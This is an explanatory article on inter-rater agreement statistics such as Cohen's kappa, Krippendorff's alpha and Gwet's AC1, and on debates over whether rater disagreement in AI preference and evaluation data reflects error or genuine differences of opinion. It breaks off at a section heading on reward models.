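# Inter-rater reliability statistics in AI preference data and evaluation

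## How agreement is calculated, and the case for requiring it

Inter-rater reliability statistics measure how much raters agree, beyond what chance would produce, when they label the same items independently. A rater is any person or model that assigns a label, score or preference to an item. Most of the statistics in use today date from the 1950s to the 1970s, when researchers in psychology, medicine and communication wanted to know whether a diagnosis, or a description of a newspaper article, depended on who had made it. AI developers now use these statistics because much of the training and evaluation of language models depends on raters' judgements.

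Much of that judgement takes the form of preference pairs, each consisting of two model responses to one prompt and a rater's choice of the better one. Developers train a reward model on these pairs to score new responses, then use its scores to train a language model. Raters also grade the output of finished models, though a large language model, called an LLM judge, now often does this instead. When raters disagree about an item, developers usually keep one gold label, typically the majority vote, and treat it as correct.

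Keeping only the gold label is safe if the disagreement came from mistakes. Some researchers argue that disagreement is information, but their objection is easier to judge once the reader knows what the statistics compute.

### From raw agreement to a coefficient

The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Raters who ignore the items will still agree some of the time, depending on how many labels there are and how often the raters use each one. Carletta (1996) calculates this chance agreement in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*. Two raters who pick at random between two equally common labels agree on half the items, and with four equally common labels they agree on a quarter. If both use one of two labels 95% of the time, still without reading the items, they agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Raw agreement of 90% would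 therefore be slightly below chance in this last case, though far above it with four equally common labels.

An agreement coefficient rescales raw agreement to take this into account. As Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out, the best-known coefficients share one form:

agreement coefficient = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

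The numerator is how far the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

The coefficients all assume that raters choose labels independently, so chance agreement is the probability that both raters give a particular label, summed over all the labels. They differ in how they estimate each rater's probability of giving a label. The crudest option treats every label as equally likely, but then adding labels that nobody uses raises the coefficient. Scott's pi (1955) pools both raters' labels and uses the pooled rates for each rater. Cohen's kappa (1960) uses each rater's own rates.

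Fleiss (1971) extended the calculation to many raters. Agreement on an item is the share of rater pairs that agree. If two of three raters say yes and the other says no, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 0.33. Fleiss called the result kappa, although it calculates chance agreement from pooled ratings, as Scott's pi does. The name has caused confusion, and papers that report "kappa" for five raters have often computed a generalised pi.

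Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement rather than agreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

where the expected disagreement is what one would find between two labels drawn at random from everything the raters assigned. The pool is the same as in Scott's pi. The draw is without replacement, though, which makes a small correction for small samples.

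An example shows how much all this matters. Suppose that two raters say whether each of 100 responses is helpful.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Rater A: no | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 0.80. A says yes to 60% of the responses and B to 40%, so chance agreement for kappa is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. For pi, the two raters' pooled labels are 100 yes and 100 no, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. For alpha, the observed disagreement is 0.20, and the disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two labels drawn without replacement from the pool of 200 differ, which is 100/199, or about 0.503.

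| Coefficient | Model of chance | Chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own label rates | 0.480 | 0.615 |
| Scott's pi (Fleiss' kappa gives the same for two raters) | Pooled label rates | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled labels, drawn without replacement | 0.497 | 0.602 |

The gap is tiny, but people have argued about it for decades. In all 20 disagreements in the example, A is more generous than B. Kappa comes out higher because this difference lowers its chance term. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, think this disqualifies kappa as a measure of reliability, since a systematic difference between raters makes data unreliable, yet here it raises the coefficient.

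Artstein and Poesio are more forgiving. They say pi and alpha measure agreement among arbitrary raters, while kappa measures agreement among the particular raters who did the work. They imagine an investor who consults an optimistic analyst and a pessimistic one. The two will seldom agree, but when both say "buy", the advice deserves more trust than if it came from two optimists. Most labelling projects, however, have several raters label a small overlapping sample and one rater label everything else, so they need to measure how interchangeable raters are, which calls for pi or alpha. The choice of statistic rarely changes the verdict. In a study with 18 raters, Artstein and Poesio computed alpha with pooled and with individual rates, and the values never differed beyond the third decimal place.

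### What alpha adds

Alpha's practical advantages matter more than its chance term. It can be calculated for any number of raters, even when some labels are missing. One of Krippendorff's worked examples has four raters and twelve items, with 7 of the 48 labels missing. The calculation uses every pair of labels available within each item and drops the one item with a single label. This suits large labelling projects, where hardly any raters label every item.

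Alpha also accounts for the distance between labels. On a five-point quality scale, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, but plain kappa treats them the same. Cohen's weighted kappa, published in 1968, accounts for the difference when there are two raters. Alpha multiplies each disagreement by a squared distance that the researcher chooses to fit the scale. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for anything else.

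The choice of distance can change the result substantially. Hayes and Krippendorff had five raters judge how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-point scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Alpha was 0.76 when they treated the scale as ordered and 0.48 when they treated the four points as unrelated categories. The ordered alpha was much higher because most of the disagreements were only one step wide.

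Unlike ordered scales, some tasks have no natural distance between answers, so researchers have to choose one. That choice can change alpha so much that a value reported without its distance function is close to meaningless. Artstein and Poesio asked raters to mark the stretch of dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. When they measured distance by where the marked stretch lay in the whole dialogue, alpha was above 0.99, because two stretches picked at random from a long dialogue would lie very far apart. When they measured the same marks by distance from the word itself, alpha fell as low as 0.12.

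### Why require agreement at all

Researchers label items to draw conclusions about those items. Hayes and Krippendorff ask whether the labels reflect properties of the items on which other people could also agree, or only the idiosyncrasies of the people who labelled them. If they reflect only idiosyncrasies, a new team with the same instructions would produce different labels, and the conclusions would change too. With preference data, the reward model would have learned the habits of one group of contractors, while its developer believes it has learned which responses are better.

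Nobody can tell which of these a label is by inspecting it, so the available evidence is agreement between independent raters. Agreement counts as evidence only if the raters work from the same written instructions, the items are roughly a random sample of the whole, and similar raters could be found elsewhere. Most importantly, the raters must not confer. If they discuss the hard cases and settle on a joint answer, their agreement will be high, but it will no longer indicate what another team would have done.

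Reliability in this sense is how consistent a measurement is when someone repeats it or another rater makes it. Validity is how well the measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Validity is usually said to require reliability, but reliability does not guarantee validity. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on the evaluation of AI systems, illustrates this with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong, and one whose readings vary at random, which cannot be usefully accurate however well it was designed. Artstein and Poesio make the same point about witnesses, noting that it is hard to know what happened when they contradict each other, but that two who agree may simply share a prejudice. Similarly, raters could have an excellent kappa because they all mistake a confident tone for a correct answer.

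This argument is strong, but it depends on the premise that each item has a single right label for the raters to converge on. That is plainly true of a room's temperature, but less clear when raters choose the better of two poems. The objection that disagreement carries information starts from cases like the poems.

The requirement came to language technology from content analysis, the systematic labelling of newspapers, broadcasts and other texts, for which Krippendorff had developed alpha. In the mid-1990s, researchers who studied dialogue had no common way to measure agreement. Carletta compared four measures from published work and found that they were unrelated to each other and that none corrected for chance agreement. One of them compared each of seven raters with the majority opinion. With two labels, this guarantees a score of at least 50%, and, as Carletta remarked, it treats the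 majority as an "expert" that is always right. A gold label made by majority vote rests on the same assumption. Carletta proposed replacing all four measures with the kappa statistic, in a version that used Scott's pooled chance term. Kappa had become the standard by the time Artstein and Poesio surveyed the field twelve years later.

### How high is high enough

Along with the coefficient, Carletta passed on a rule of thumb from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook: reliability above 0.8 is good, and reliability between 0.67 and 0.8 allows tentative conclusions. Carletta also included Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the labels will be used. Later papers repeated the numbers more often than the caveat. *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use*, an early study to adopt the rule, cites Carletta for it but omits the caveat and gives the lower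 limit as 0.68.

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 threshold to a remark about practice in content analysis, where correlations between two hand-labelled variables tended to be statistically insignificant if the labels had a reliability below 0.8. The figure therefore describes how much noise a certain kind of correlational study could tolerate, and was not a finding about training data. The lower limit of 0.67 has even less support. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff offered it very cautiously in 1980 and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

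Medicine has a much more lenient convention, from Landis and Koch (1977), who called values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. The cutoffs are evenly spaced at 0.2 and don't follow from how kappa is calculated, but they remain popular. For example, *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) uses them to interpret agreement between a language model and expert reviewers on child welfare records.

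The same result can look much better under one convention than under the other. In *WordNet-feelings* (2018), two raters sorted 100 items into six categories with a raw agreement of 0.878 and a kappa of 0.687. That kappa is substantial on Landis and Koch's scale, but only just high enough to support tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule. The paper notes that there is no consensus on an acceptable kappa, since the value reflects the difficulty of the task as much as anything.

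Sampling error is a further complication that a bare threshold hides. Hayes and Krippendorff resampled the ratings of their 40 newspaper articles 10,000 times and got a 95% interval for alpha from 0.71 to 0.81. They put the probability that the true value lay below 0.80 at about 95%, and below 0.70 at about 1%. Data like these almost certainly fail one common standard and almost certainly pass another. (Showing that alpha is significantly above zero would be no help, because nobody wants data that are merely better than random.)

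Artstein and Poesio call choosing an adequate level of agreement "little more than a black art". In their own projects, only values above 0.8 accompanied labels of reasonable quality, so they would set any required threshold there. But they doubt that one threshold fits all purposes, and note that useful collections of labelled dialogue have had agreement of around 0.7. They would prefer that researchers publish how they collected the labels, along with the full table of which annotator gave which label.

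### High agreement, low kappa

Another reason to want the full table is that raters can agree on nearly everything and still get a very low kappa, as Feinstein and Cicchetti pointed out in 1990. Both rows below describe 100 items with a raw agreement of 0.90.

| | Both yes | Both no | Only A yes | Only B yes | Chance agreement (kappa) | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced labels | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
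| Lopsided labels | 88 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.89 |

With lopsided labels, each rater says yes 93% of the time, so kappa's chance agreement is 0.93² + 0.07², or about 0.87. Agreement can exceed chance by at most 0.13, and the raters exceeded it by 0.03. Anyone who labels model output for something rare, such as dangerous instructions, will eventually get a low kappa even though the raters agree on most items.

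In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) attributes the problem to the chance term. In Gwet's first example, two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. Both say yes for 118 people and they disagree on the other 7. Raw agreement is 0.944, but Scott's pi is −0.03, which Gwet considers absurd. Gwet instead assumes that raters guess on only some items, and that they agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing. Chance agreement is then the probability that at least one rater guesses, multiplied by the probability that the raters agree when that happens. With two labels, Gwet sets the second probability at 1/2. The first can't be observed, so Gwet approximates it by how evenly the raters use the labels, using 4p(1 − p), where p is the average rate of yes. This equals 1 when the labels split evenly and shrinks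 towards 0 as one label takes over. The product, 2p(1 − p), is the chance term of Gwet's coefficient, AC1. For the lopsided labels, where p is 0.93 and raw agreement is 0.90, the chance term is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13), or about 0.89.

The case for AC1 depends on the assumption that lopsided labels are a sign of little guessing. Suppose two raters never look at the items and say yes 95% of the time out of habit. They agree on 90.5% of the items, and kappa is 0, as it should be. AC1 is about 0.90 because it models guessing as a coin toss between the labels, which doesn't describe raters with a strong habit.

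Artstein and Poesio think the low kappa is correct. They argue that reliability is the ability to tell the categories apart, and that when one label is very common, raters can reach high agreement without doing so. The remaining test is whether they agree on the rare label. Artstein and Poesio show that with one common and one rare label, kappa is roughly the share of one rater's rare labels that the other rater confirms. In the lopsided labels, each rater says no 7 times, and both say no to the same item in 2 cases. That share is 2 in 7, or 0.29, which a small correction lowers to the 0.23 in the table. In Gwet's own example, the raters did not agree on any negative cases.

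The reply seems correct if the data are meant for studying the rare label. A kappa of 0.23 does not mean that most of the 100 labels are wrong, and a user who needs only a rough overall rate of yes may find them good enough. But a team that wants to train a filter on the 7 or so noes has very few reliable examples, and an AC1 of 0.89 would not show this. The prevalence-adjusted kappa that some papers print beside the ordinary one doesn't help much either. It again treats all labels as equally likely, so for two labels it is twice the raw agreement minus 1, which gives 0.80 in both rows.

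### Noise and pattern

For training data, the kind of disagreement between raters may matter more than the amount, and Reidsma and Carletta tested this with a simulation. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and a known true label out of five. They then corrupted the labels the way a human rater might, producing 200 versions with kappa ranging from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000, against both the corrupted labels, which are all a real project has, and the true ones.

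When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because some of its apparent mistakes were correct answers to items the simulated rater had mislabeled. The network could avoid reproducing random errors even at very low values of kappa, because they had no pattern to learn.

The result reversed when the simulated rater overused the rarest of the five labels. The network learned the pattern in these errors, and because the corrupted test labels contained the same pattern, measured accuracy came out higher than true accuracy. When the feature predicted the label very strongly, this happened only below a kappa of about 0.55. When the relationship was moderate or strong, it happened at values that researchers commonly tolerate, and when it was weak, it could happen above 0.8.

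A single feature with five values is much simpler than the whole responses a reward model reads, but the mechanism requires only that raters' errors follow a pattern and that the learner can find patterns. Picking the longer response when unsure would be one such pattern, and the more consistently raters shared this habit, the higher their kappa would be.

Artstein and Poesio, who saw the result before their survey went to press, accept that agreement coefficients should not be used to certify data for machine learning, but reply that the coefficients were never meant for that. A reliability study tests whether the labels capture something observable, and a model can generalise well from labels that mean nothing. This argument supports requiring agreement as a check on the labelling scheme, but it does not support 0.8 as a pass mark for training data.

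Reidsma and Carletta suggest setting aside the items on which two raters agree and testing whether their labels on the remaining items are related. The labels should be unrelated if the disagreements are noise, but they will be related if, for example, one rater keeps labelling rhetorical questions as yes/no questions while the other gets both right. The test can miss patterns that a learner would find, particularly when only a small part of the data has labels from more than one rater.

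## The case that disagreement carries information

Reidsma and Carletta worried that a model could learn patterns in disagreement by mistake. Other researchers want to keep those patterns because they may reveal something about the items or the people who labelled them. Aroyo and Welty (2015) put this view most bluntly in *Truth Is a Lie*. The usual reading of agreement coefficients assumes that every item has one correct label, which they call a fallacy wherever a task involves interpretation. They even claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative".

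Their examples support a more modest claim, that raters can disagree because a sentence is ambiguous. Raters read sentences from medical texts and chose the relation each sentence expressed between two marked terms. For a sentence linking gadolinium agents to the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis, some raters chose "cause" and others "side effect". By definition, a cause always produces its effect and a side effect only may, but the sentence doesn't settle which applies, and neither group misread it. Another sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and every rater chose "treats". A third said that when antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Raters disagreed about this one because it only implies that antibiotics treat the disease. A majority vote could give both typhus sentences the same label,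 and a model would then train on them as equally good examples.

Disagreement can come from an ambiguous item, from a label scheme whose distinctions don't show up in the text, or from a careless rater. A single kappa for the whole dataset doesn't separate these three sources.

The usual remedy for low agreement is to write longer instructions, which Aroyo and Welty think raises agreement without improving the data. The guidelines for the ACE 2002 dataset required raters to assume that geographic relations never change. Raters therefore had to label Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington in a sentence about her going elsewhere to escape the chaos there. Following such a rule makes raters agree more, which raises the coefficient, but the label is wrong on the most natural reading. This criticism holds even if truth isn't relative, because it requires only that some items have more than one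 reasonable label and that a rule can force raters to agree on a bad one.

### Scoring items, raters and labels together

Aroyo and Welty's alternative, CrowdTruth, gives each item to many raters and uses their disagreement to find the source of the problem. In the medical task, each rater's answer becomes a vector of 14 numbers, one for each of twelve relations plus "other" and "none". The options the rater chose get a 1, and the rest get a 0. Adding the raters' vectors gives a vector for the item.

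The score for a label is the cosine similarity between the item's vector and the vector it would have if everyone had chosen only that label. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction, and here it comes to

label score = number of raters who chose the label / √(sum of the squared counts for all labels)

*Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty, 2017) gives the example of a sentence that calls a bone disease a complication of kidney failure. "Cause" got ten votes, "symptom" got two, and three other relations got one each. "Cause" therefore scores 10/√107, or about 0.97, and "symptom" scores 0.19. In a less clear sentence, the top label got seven votes, two others got three each, and two more got one each, so the top score was 0.84. A developer can train on these scores instead of a gold label, so that unclear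 examples count for less.

A low score could also reflect careless raters, however. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, deal with this by calculating three quality scores that depend on one another:

- An item's quality is the average cosine similarity between pairs of its raters, with more weight on pairs of good raters.
- A rater's quality is their average similarity to each other rater, multiplied by their average similarity to everyone else's combined answers. Clear items count for more.
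- A label's quality is the probability that one rater chooses it for an item, given that another rater has. Low-quality labels count for less whenever the method compares two raters.

All the scores start at 1, and the method recalculates them until they stop changing.

Suppose that raters A and B choose "cause" for a sentence and C chooses "treat". One of the three pairs agrees, so the item's quality starts at 0.33, as it would in Fleiss' calculation. If C disagrees with everyone about everything, C's quality might drop to 0.2 while A and B settle at 0.9. The pair A and B then has a weight of 0.81 and the other two pairs have 0.18 each, so the item's quality rises to 0.81/1.17, or 0.69. C's answer no longer makes the sentence look ambiguous. Raters' quality scores also fall only slightly when they disagree about a sentence that divides everyone.

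CrowdTruth judges the quality of raters by their agreement with other raters. If 12 of 15 raters share one view on every item and the other three share another, the first pass gives each rater in the majority a quality of about 0.76 and each of the three about 0.02. The three would have almost no influence on the results, even if they understood the task perfectly. CrowdTruth therefore works better when raters disagree because a sentence is ambiguous than when they disagree because their opinions differ.

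The medical experiment used the simpler scores, without this weighting. Fifteen raters labeled each of 3,984 sentences, at a cost of $0.66 per sentence. For 975 of the sentences, Dumitrache and colleagues also bought an expert label, at about $2.00 each, from medical students who had just taken the US licensing exam. They then trained classifiers to detect "cause" and "treat" relations, using four sets of labels for those 975 sentences. The table shows each classifier's F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detected relations that are real) and recall (the share of real relations that the classifier detects).

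| Training labels | F1, "cause" | F1, "treat" |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdTruth scores | 0.642 | 0.854 |
| One expert | 0.638 | 0.832 |
| One crowd rater, picked at random | 0.483 | 0.811 |
| Automatic labels from a database of known relations | 0.575 | 0.856 |

The crowd did at least as well as the experts, who also made mistakes. The experts marked "cause" in a sentence that only mentioned a relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease, because they knew that one causes the other. The automatic labels did as well as the crowd on "treat" here, but did worse on the full set of sentences (0.736 against the crowd's 0.880).

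The experiment doesn't isolate the value of disagreement. Labels from many raters beat labels from one, but Dumitrache and colleagues did not train the classifier on a plain majority vote of the same raters, so the gain could come from averaging out mistakes. Scoring the classifiers also required one correct answer per sentence, so the team removed 32 sentences for "cause" and 15 for "treat" because its own members could not agree on them, even though CrowdTruth was motivated by sentences like these.

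### Predicting each rater's label

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) compared their method with majority vote. They expected majority voting to do badly because different raters label different items. If most of one group finds a phrase hateful and most of another doesn't, two similar posts can get opposite gold labels even though every rater was consistent. A model trained on individual labels, with the rater identified for each, can learn how both groups label.

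They built three such models on BERT, an early language model that turns a text into a vector. The ensemble trains a separate copy of BERT on each rater's labels. The multi-label model trains one copy with one output per rater. The multi-task model also trains one copy, but treats each rater as a separate task with its own final layer. Each model predicts the gold label by taking a majority vote of the labels it predicts for the raters. The baseline is a copy of BERT trained on the raters' actual majority vote.

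The first test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labelled as hate speech or not, with about three raters per post. The baseline had an F1 of 57.3 out of 100 against the actual majority vote, and the multi-task model had 59.5, a significant improvement. The multi-label model scored 56.9 and the ensemble 53.5, probably because some of the ensemble's copies had few examples to learn from.

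The second test used GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts that 82 raters had labelled for emotions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives the dataset's kappa as 0.27, far below both of Krippendorff's limits. The multi-task model beat the baseline on two of six emotions, and on four of six when Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between training runs, so keeping the raters separate did not reliably improve accuracy, though it added little to the training time.

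Models that predict each rater's label can also be used to predict disagreement. Davani and colleagues measured disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the share of raters who say yes, and compared the value from the predicted labels with the value from the real ones. On the Gab posts, the correlation was about 0.47 for the multi-label and multi-task models, higher than for two standard measures of a single model's confidence. That is only moderate, but with three raters the real value can only be 0 or 0.22, which limits how closely any prediction could match it. Predicted disagreement averaged 0.17 where the multi-task model got the gold label wrong and 0.05 where it got it right, so a platform could use it to pick posts for human review. A separate model that predicted disagreement directly did equally well, so this benefit does not depend on modelling individual raters.

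### Who the rater is

These models capture differences between raters but don't explain them. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts, then about their beliefs. The more strongly raters endorsed racist beliefs, the less racist they found the five anti-Black posts (r = −0.57). Racism ratings for these posts were also lower among more conservative raters (r = −0.44) and higher among those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm (r = 0.53). The raters' own race mattered much less. Black raters found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white raters did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups did not differ significantly on posts in African American English.

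These correlations use each rater's average over several posts, which reduces the noise from single labels. In a second study, closer to an ordinary labelling project, 173 raters labelled 571 posts, with six raters per post. Raters' racist beliefs and their beliefs about the harm of hate speech still predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts, but their race and politics were no longer significant predictors.

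This kind of disagreement carries information about the raters, but that doesn't mean a content filter should give all their views equal weight. Few developers would want a filter to learn from the raters with the most racist beliefs. Developers who use majority voting are still choosing whose views count, because the majority depends on whom they recruit.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 US raters judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. The majority label differed from a safety expert's gold label on 34% of conversations. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

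Such a one-sided gap is unlikely to be random error. The experts, who help write the safety guidelines, may have spotted violations that the crowd missed, or the crowd may have a more relaxed idea of safety. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they still need better ways to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, makes the much stronger claim that majority voting is a primary site of demographic discrimination and typically favours a Western, white, male perspective. If demographic groups have such distinct perspectives, knowing a rater's group should help predict that rater's labels.

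Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, found that adding raters' demographic groups to the multi-task model did not significantly improve it. They applied the model to 5,002 raters' toxicity judgments of 22,360 comments, and added a layer shared by raters of the same gender, age band, education or sexuality. As a control, they shuffled the raters among the groups at random. The real groups were not significantly better than the random ones either. For women, F1 was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with gender and 62.41 with random groups. The title refers to the mistake of inferring how individuals behave from the average of their group.

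But the model already had about 22 labels from each rater, which probably revealed more than age or gender could. Demographics might still help with a rater about whom the developer knows nothing else. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) also reports mixed evidence, from a 2025 competition on learning from disagreement. Entrants had to predict either the spread of labels for each item or each rater's label. Two teams showed a language model examples of a rater's earlier labels. Another used demographic traits and got its largest gains from nationality and ethnicity, but warned about the limits of relying on them.

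### How much of it is error

One of the competition's four datasets illustrates the risk of predicting labels exactly as raters gave them. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave four raters 500 pairs of sentences on which earlier raters had disagreed. For each pair, the raters decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and they explained each choice. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written it.

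The raters rejected 221 of their own 1,933 explanations, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues count self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 items (37.6%). Often another rater had chosen the same label for a reason that was not rejected, but 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) lost the support of everyone who had chosen them. The competition used the first-round labels, so it rewarded systems for reproducing choices that the raters had since withdrawn.

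Removing the labels that raters rejected when they reviewed their own choices raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept any label that at least two of the other three raters approved, even if the rater who chose it no longer did, alpha was 0.69. Part of that further increase is automatic, since removing labels that other raters dislike is bound to make the rest look more consistent. But some disagreement remained, with items averaging 1.50 labels after raters judged their own and 1.28 after the other raters judged them, down from 1.76.

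The second look is also an imperfect test of error. The raters could see everyone's explanations, so some may have changed their minds without having made a mistake. In one case, a rater withdrew the label "contradiction" although two of the other three found the explanation sensible. The error rate may also differ in ordinary data, where most items have not already proved difficult. Still, the study found both error and lasting variation in the same dataset, and the first round of labels could not have separated them. To tell them apart, a developer has to collect more information, such as explanations or a second judgement from the same rater.

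### More items or more raters

All of this costs money, and so do extra raters. Most projects collect three to five labels per item, but the medical scores in CrowdTruth stabilized only at about ten raters per sentence, and Aroyo and Welty's earlier tests suggested 15 to 20. With a fixed budget, more raters per item means fewer items.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied this trade-off for evaluations that compare two models. They drew ratings at random from DICES as the human reference, and drew again from the same conversations to represent model A. For model B, they made a similar draw and randomly changed a fraction of the responses. This made model A better by construction, so they could test how many ratings it took to detect the difference. They measured accuracy as how often a model's most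 common label for an item matched the reference's.

The result depended on how the simulation drew the raters. Drawing new raters for each item treats all the ratings as independent, but real raters label many items, and a strict rater pushes all of those ratings in the same direction. With 5,000 ratings, 40 raters per item and 30% of B's responses changed, the comparison gave p = 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each item. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the models were equally good.) When the simulation used the same raters for every item, p rose to 0.045, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. With 20% of responses changed, 25,000 ratings were enough for a significant result with new raters for each item, but even 50,000 were not enough with the same raters throughout.

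The best way to divide the budget varied with the measure and the dataset. On DICES, a measure that compared the full spread of labels needed only 1,000 ratings, from 100 raters on each of ten conversations. On a set of social media comments labelled for toxicity, accuracy worked best as a measure with one rater per comment. Having many raters per item is therefore most useful when a team wants to know how opinion divides, and less useful when it will reduce the ratings to gold labels. Ten conversations would still be a risky basis for choosing a model. Model B's faults were random and could appear in any conversation, but a real model might fail only on medical questions, and a sample of ten could easily include none.

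## Whether disagreement in preference data is error or difference of opinion

Raters who choose between two model responses often disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper about training a model to write summaries, raters agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports 72.6% agreement among the raters who labelled its training data and 77.3% in a second group that had not taken the screening test. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, reports agreement of only about 63% between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. The dataset excluded the closest calls, those in which the crowdworker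 had expressed the weakest available preference.

These are raw percentages. When two responses appear in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so 72.6% corresponds to an agreement coefficient of roughly 0.45, and 63% to 0.26. In an earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing among four responses. Chance agreement in that case is 25%, so the coefficient is about 0.47. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports raw agreement of 78.0% and a kappa of 0.527 for two raters on 200 examples. None of these coefficients reaches Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.67.

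Coefficients are also low in two datasets in which several raters judged every pair. MultiPref contains about 10,000 preference pairs, and four raters judged each pair by calling one response slightly or significantly better or declaring a tie. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This statistic penalises each disagreement by its squared distance on the scale. Such figures depend on which samples the publisher has removed. The original release of HelpSteer2 had about 10,000 samples because its creators left out those with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back. Kappa would almost certainly be higher without them, although the raters and their instructions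 were the same.

Rater error and difference of opinion can produce the same low coefficient. Suppose all raters prefer the same response, but each picks the wrong one 16% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of the time. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 16% of raters prefer the other response. Two raters drawn at random again agree 73% of the time. Majority voting would correct the errors in the first case but erase the minority's preference in the second.

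When raters agree more after discussion, their earlier disagreements could still have been either errors or differences of opinion. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of comparisons they had discussed. They may have caught each other's mistakes or deferred to a colleague.

### What raters disagree about

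Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement between raters. They counted a pair of responses as diverging if its raters disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them had only slight preferences or saw a tie. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. They studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes, more than one of which could apply to a pair.

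| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
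| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than from raters' errors. The table supports this less well than it seems to, because its "errors" are mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, that some raters missed or minded less than others did. It has no category for raters who misread the prompt or clicked at random. If a rater did either when comparing a long response with a short one, the resulting disagreement could easily be mistaken for a difference in taste about length.

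The analysis also lacks a comparison with pairs on which raters agreed, many of which probably differ in length too. Nobody asked the raters to reconsider their labels. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues did so with their sentence pairs, the raters withdrew some of their own labels. The causes in the table gave raters something to differ about, so sincere disagreement is plausible, particularly over refusals and ambiguous prompts, but the percentages are too uncertain to establish how much is sincere.

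### What a reward model learns from divided raters

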